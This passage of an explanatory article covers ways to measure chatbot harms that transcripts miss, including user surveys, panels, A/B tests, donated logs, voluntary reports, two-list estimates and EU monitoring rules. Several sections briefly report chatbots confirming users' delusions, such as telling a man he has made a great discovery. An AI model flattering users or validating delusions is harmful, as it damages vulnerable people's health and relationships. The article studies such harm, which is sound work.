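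The tests are good evidence that a parent may receive no alert, at least in the first hours after setting up an account. They can't show how often this happens to real families, most of whom will have linked their accounts long before a crisis. OpenAI could find out by randomly sampling a few hundred real linked accounts on which a teenager had discussed suicide, and checking how many parents received an alert and how long it took.

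## Asking and following users to find harm that transcripts miss

A transcript ends when the user stops typing, so reviewers can't see what the person did next. If someone asks whether to stop taking an antidepressant and gets a cautious answer, the conversation looks harmless whether or not they then stop. Reviewers can also miss harm that builds up over hundreds of conversations, such as a user slowly losing touch with friends, because each conversation may look fine alone. Nor can reviewers see how this affects the friends, who may never have used the chatbot. To find these harms, somebody has to ask people or check other records of their lives.

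### Asking a random sample of users

A company can draw accounts at random from everyone who used its chatbot in a given month, including people who have since quit, and send them a survey a few weeks later. It should draw accounts rather than conversations, because otherwise a person with 300 conversations would be 100 times as likely to receive the survey as a person with three.

The most useful questions are about the person's life rather than the chatbot. If a chatbot has confirmed a user's delusion, the user may well call the chatbot helpful, just as they might have clicked thumbs-up. But they can still say whether they have left their job, stopped taking a medicine or seen a friend in the past week.

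Most people ignore surveys, however. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a workshop participant who expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy ones to answer. If the company keeps a list of the people it invited, it at least knows who didn't answer, though not what they would have said.

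In 1946, the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published a remedy, which is to pick some of the silent people at random and work hard to get answers from them. Suppose a company emails 20,000 users and 2,000 answer, of whom 71 percent approve of the chatbot. It then picks 1,000 of the 18,000 silent users at random and keeps contacting them until they reply. Of these, 55 percent approve. The people who answered the first email represent a tenth of all users and the silent ones nine tenths, so the combined estimate is

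0.1 × 71 + 0.9 × 55 = 56.6 percent

The first 2,000 answers gave a figure 14 points higher, with an apparent margin of error of two points. The combined estimate has a margin of about 2.8 points. Pursuing all 18,000 users who did not answer would reduce that to about 0.7 points, but it would take 18 times as much follow-up.

Statistical agencies use this method because repeated follow-up is expensive. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, by Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel, describes business surveys in which most successive attempts to reach a large firm cost more than the one before. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, by Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), reports that the Canadian Social Survey twice limited its telephone follow-up to a random part of the sample. According to the research organisation NORC, the Census Bureau posted questionnaires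 for the American Community Survey in the first month, telephoned in the second, and then selected only a subsample of the households that still hadn't answered. A chatbot company may have only a user's email address, so it would probably have to offer money for a response.

The method's main weakness is that some people never answer. If only 600 of the 1,000 reply, and 55 percent of those approve, the company knows nothing about the other 400. Depending on what they think, overall approval could be from 37 to 73 percent. That range is wide, but without follow-up it would have been 7 to 97 percent.

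### Weighting the answers

Companies can also weight survey answers, as they can thumbs ratings, so that the sample matches all users on recorded characteristics. If daily users are a fifth of all users but give half of the answers, each daily user's answer would count as 0.4 and each occasional user's as 1.6.

Weighting answers by frequency of use doesn't help if embarrassment keeps people silent. Suppose 4 percent of users have done something they regret on the chatbot's advice, and they are half as likely to answer as others who use the chatbot equally often. The weighted estimate would be only about 2 percent, even though the sample matched the user base on frequency of use. Following up with the silent users could reveal the problem by getting answers from some of the embarrassed people.

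Surveys wouldn't be a good way to count rare harm even if everyone responded. If 1 in 1,000 users suffered a severe harm, 3,000 answers would include about three real cases. If 1 percent of people misread the question and ticked the wrong box, there would also be about 30 false reports. Interviewers could call back everyone who reported severe harm and ask what happened, which is affordable for so few people, but they would still miss anyone who was harmed and answered no.

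### Following the same people over time

A single survey can show that heavy users are lonelier than light users, but not whether they were lonely before they started using chatbots. To find that out, researchers need a *panel*, a group of people who agree to answer questions repeatedly. Ideally, they recruit the panel at random from the whole population, so that it includes people who don't use chatbots.

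Pew Research Center runs such a group, the American Trends Panel. In June 2026, it asked 3,488 members about chatbots as support for people with loneliness, depression or stress. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that 39 percent said chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, and 19 percent said the opposite. These are opinions about other people, so they aren't evidence of harm. But researchers could ask members of a panel like this about their own lives, including whether a partner or friend has withdrawn from them since that person started using a chatbot. This is one of the few ways to hear from people harmed by someone else's chatbot conversations, though someone who receives a cruel message may not know that a chatbot helped write it.

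The closest existing study followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional or custom-made characters. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,182 American users through the survey platform Prolific and surveyed them again about a year later. The participants were volunteers who had all used the service for more than a month and talked with at least three characters, so the study left out anyone who quit after trying Character.AI once. Participants received $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second, for a total of only about $9,100.

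Only 439 people completed the second survey, a dropout rate of 63 percent, mostly because about 60 percent of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific and the researchers couldn't contact them. More than 90 percent of the roughly 480 who were still active answered. A company that could reach people through their accounts might keep far more of its participants.

Participants with lower well-being in the first survey were more likely to return, and those who used chatbots most intensively were less likely to. This could make average well-being appear to fall between the surveys even if nobody's had changed. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier well-being and estimated chance of returning, but they acknowledge that this can't remove bias from things they didn't measure. If some users became so absorbed in their chatbot that they stopped answering surveys,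 the study would have lost the users it most needed to follow.

Among those who returned for the second survey, the habit tended to last. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for company a year later and to tell them personal things. Of the 331 people still using chatbots, 173 described their relationship with them in terms of companionship in the first survey, and 217 did in the second.

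Heavier users in the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This indirect link between chatbot use and well-being was very weak, at about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of extra chatbot use. The chatbot also may not have caused it. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so a participant might have lost their usual company after moving to a new city and then turned to Character.AI.

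If the chatbot was partly responsible, reading transcripts might never have revealed it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pattern of use can be harmful even when no single exchange is. A reviewer could read a year of friendly conversations about a television series, find nothing wrong, and have no way of knowing that the user no longer watches it with a sister.

More frequent surveys give better evidence about whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four Western countries four times over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots socially more often four months later, and people whose social use increased tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. But when they used a broader measure of social connection, only the first result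 held up. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

Between 26 and 30 percent of participants in that study used chatbots socially at any one time. At that rate, a panel the size of Pew's would contain about 1,000 social users, and a harm that affected 1 in 1,000 of them each year would appear about once a year. Panels are therefore much better for detecting small changes in many people than for detecting rare disasters.

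### Adding random assignment

Even a long panel study can't fully separate the effects of a chatbot from the reasons people use it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* describes a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. They found that these assignments had no significant effects on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes regardless of their assignment. Heavy use may have made them worse off, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

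Companies already assign users to different versions at random in A/B tests, so they could survey a random sample from each group a month or two later, including people who had quit. Any difference larger than chance would explain would then be due to the version, provided the two groups were equally willing to answer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in well-being, a company would need about 1,570 answers per version, and to detect a difference of 0.02 it would need about 39,000. Most university studies could not collect nearly that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users easily could.

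An A/B test followed by a survey compares two versions of a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. If both versions make users equally lonely, the survey will find no difference. It can also miss harm that takes longer to develop than the company is willing to wait.

### Linking answers to conversations

With consent, researchers can match a panel member's answers to their chat logs. They could then check what kinds of conversations people had before they became lonelier or stopped a medicine, and tell transcript reviewers what to look for.

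*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, and only 237 of them (21 percent) contributed chat histories. Those who declined are at least easier to study than users who never rate a chat, because they still answered the survey. If they report more regret or loneliness than those who shared their chats, researchers know that the shared chats give too favourable a picture.

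Some evidence suggests that people who share their logs use chatbots about as much as those who don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that participants who later donated their ChatGPT histories and those who did not both typically had about one conversation every four days. But all of them were established users whom the researchers had already selected for a study. The comparison also concerned how often they used ChatGPT, which doesn't show whether the two groups were equally likely to talk to it about suicide.

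Outsiders can collect logs without a company's help. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), researchers paid people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to download their complete ChatGPT histories with OpenAI's export tool. A program on each participant's own computer removed names and email addresses before the upload. Complete histories let researchers follow a person across many conversations, which isn't possible with a random sample of single conversations. But the researchers recruited through the crowdsourcing website Clickworker, and they say their sample doesn't represent the four countries.

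### Waiting for reports and looking for cases

Companies and regulators can also invite people to report harm when it happens. This is cheap, covers every user, and lets relatives and other bystanders report harm too. Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades, so there is good evidence about how many cases such systems miss.

Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed that evidence in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). They used 37 studies from 12 countries to compare the number of side effects reported with the number that had occurred. In the median study, 94 percent went unreported. Among studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85 percent.

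The unreported share varies too much for a regulator to estimate total cases by multiplying the number of reports by about 17, which would work if the share were always 94 percent. In the middle half of the studies it ranged from 82 to 98 percent, so 200 reports could mean about 1,100 cases or 10,000. The share can also change while the true rate of harm stays the same. A participant in one of the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. If reports of chatbot-related delusions tripled in the week after a newspaper investigation, nobody could tell from the reports alone whether delusions had become more common.

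Reports are much better at revealing that a kind of harm exists, as they did with RotaShield. If a woman reports that her husband has stopped sleeping because a chatbot says he has made a great discovery, that single report can alert a company to a danger that none of its tests covered. Someone then has to confirm what happened and find out how common it is.

In *active surveillance*, investigators look for cases without waiting for complaints. The US Food and Drug Administration does this through its Sentinel system, which uses records that insurers and health systems already keep. The agency sends them a question, such as how many people went to hospital within a month of starting a drug. They answer it from their own data and return summary results, so most patient records stay with them. Because Sentinel covers people who took the drug and were fine as well as those who fell ill, it can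 estimate how often people who take the drug fall ill.

In *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (2014), Yih, Lieu and colleagues used Sentinel's pilot programme to study more than 500,000 first doses of RotaTeq. They estimated that the vaccine caused about 1.5 extra cases of bowel obstruction per 100,000 infants, too few for Merck's trial to have detected.

Researchers could do something similar for chatbots by asking every patient admitted to a group of hospitals with psychosis about their recent chatbot use, whether or not a doctor suspects a connection. This would be expensive and intrusive, and the results would be hard to interpret because, with more than a billion people using AI, many who become psychotic will have used a chatbot by coincidence. Vaccine researchers can check whether illnesses cluster in the days after a dose, but people use chatbots continually.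 A model update may be the closest thing to a dose, since it reaches many people on a known date. With users' consent, researchers could compare admissions in the months before and after an update, although one that lasted only a few days, like OpenAI's in April 2025, would probably have too small an effect on admissions to detect.

### Estimating the total from two lists

A company with both voluntary reports and an audit can sometimes estimate how many cases neither one found. Suppose users report 200 harmful conversations in a month, auditors searching the logs find 300, and 20 conversations are on both lists. Users had reported 20 of the auditors' 300 cases, or one in 15. If they reported the same share of all harmful conversations, then 200 reports imply a total of 200 × 15, or 3,000. In general,

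estimated total = reports × audit finds ÷ cases on both lists

The two lists contain 480 different conversations, so by this estimate about 2,520 harmful conversations are on neither. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The calculation takes little work once the lists exist, but it is imprecise when the overlap is small. With only 20 shared cases, the total could plausibly be from about 2,000 to almost 5,000.

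A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that auditors are no more likely to find a reported case than an unreported one. This is often false, because both users and auditors recognise threats more easily than subtle manipulation. The table shows how the same two lists could come from 4,000 harmful conversations instead of 3,000.

| | Obvious harm | Subtle harm | Both kinds together |
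|---|---|---|---|
| True number of cases | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Users report | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Auditors find | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| On both lists | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Estimate from the overlap | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

The formula works within each kind of harm but underestimates the total when the company combines the kinds. The company can fix this by estimating each kind separately and adding the results, provided it can tell obvious cases from subtle ones.

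Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If auditors avoid duplicating work by skipping most conversations that users have already reported, the overlap might fall from 20 to 5 and the estimate would rise to 12,000. Failing to recognise that a user report and an audit finding refer to the same conversation also lowers the overlap and raises the estimate.

Auditors can avoid some of this dependence by drawing conversations at random. But if they know each conversation's chance of selection, they can estimate the harm visible in transcripts directly, as in the previous section, and the overlap mainly shows how often users report it. Both approaches miss harm that neither users nor auditors can see. If another 10,000 people had slowly lost touch with their friends without noticing why, and their transcripts looked harmless, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 3,000.

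### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them after release. As Frik and colleagues summarise it, providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a system's lifetime. They must also have a written monitoring plan. A company that only waited for users to click thumbs ratings would find it hard to show that it was collecting data actively, but the Act doesn't prescribe a random sample, a user survey or a panel.

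The high-risk category covers certain listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, and AI in some products that already need outside safety checks, such as medical devices. A general chatbot doesn't fall into it just because many people use it. A company selling a chatbot to screen applicants would therefore have the duty, while a company whose general assistant talks with lonely people at night might not.

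The duty's start date is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the requirements for them, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't expressly postpone the monitoring duty, which is in a different chapter and falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in an online policy tracker, therefore treats the duty as in force since that date for AI in many regulated products. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and it is hard to see how a regulator could enforce it before the classification rules apply, so the later dates are probably the ones that matter in practice.

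The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template for companies. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Chatbot companies replace their models so often that the exemption might not protect them for long.

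NIST's report, which imposes no duties, draws on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers to describe what makes monitoring difficult. Workshop participants said that companies have little incentive to report incidents, and that even studies exempt from full ethical review can wait months for approval. According to the papers, incident databases each use their own criteria, and people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can.

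Rao and colleagues also cite a paper on how incident reporting could capture harm that is spread across thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them. Zhang and colleagues found an association between chatbot use and well-being that is too small to observe in any one person. If it does reflect harm, no user could have noticed and reported it, and researchers could detect it only by comparing large groups.
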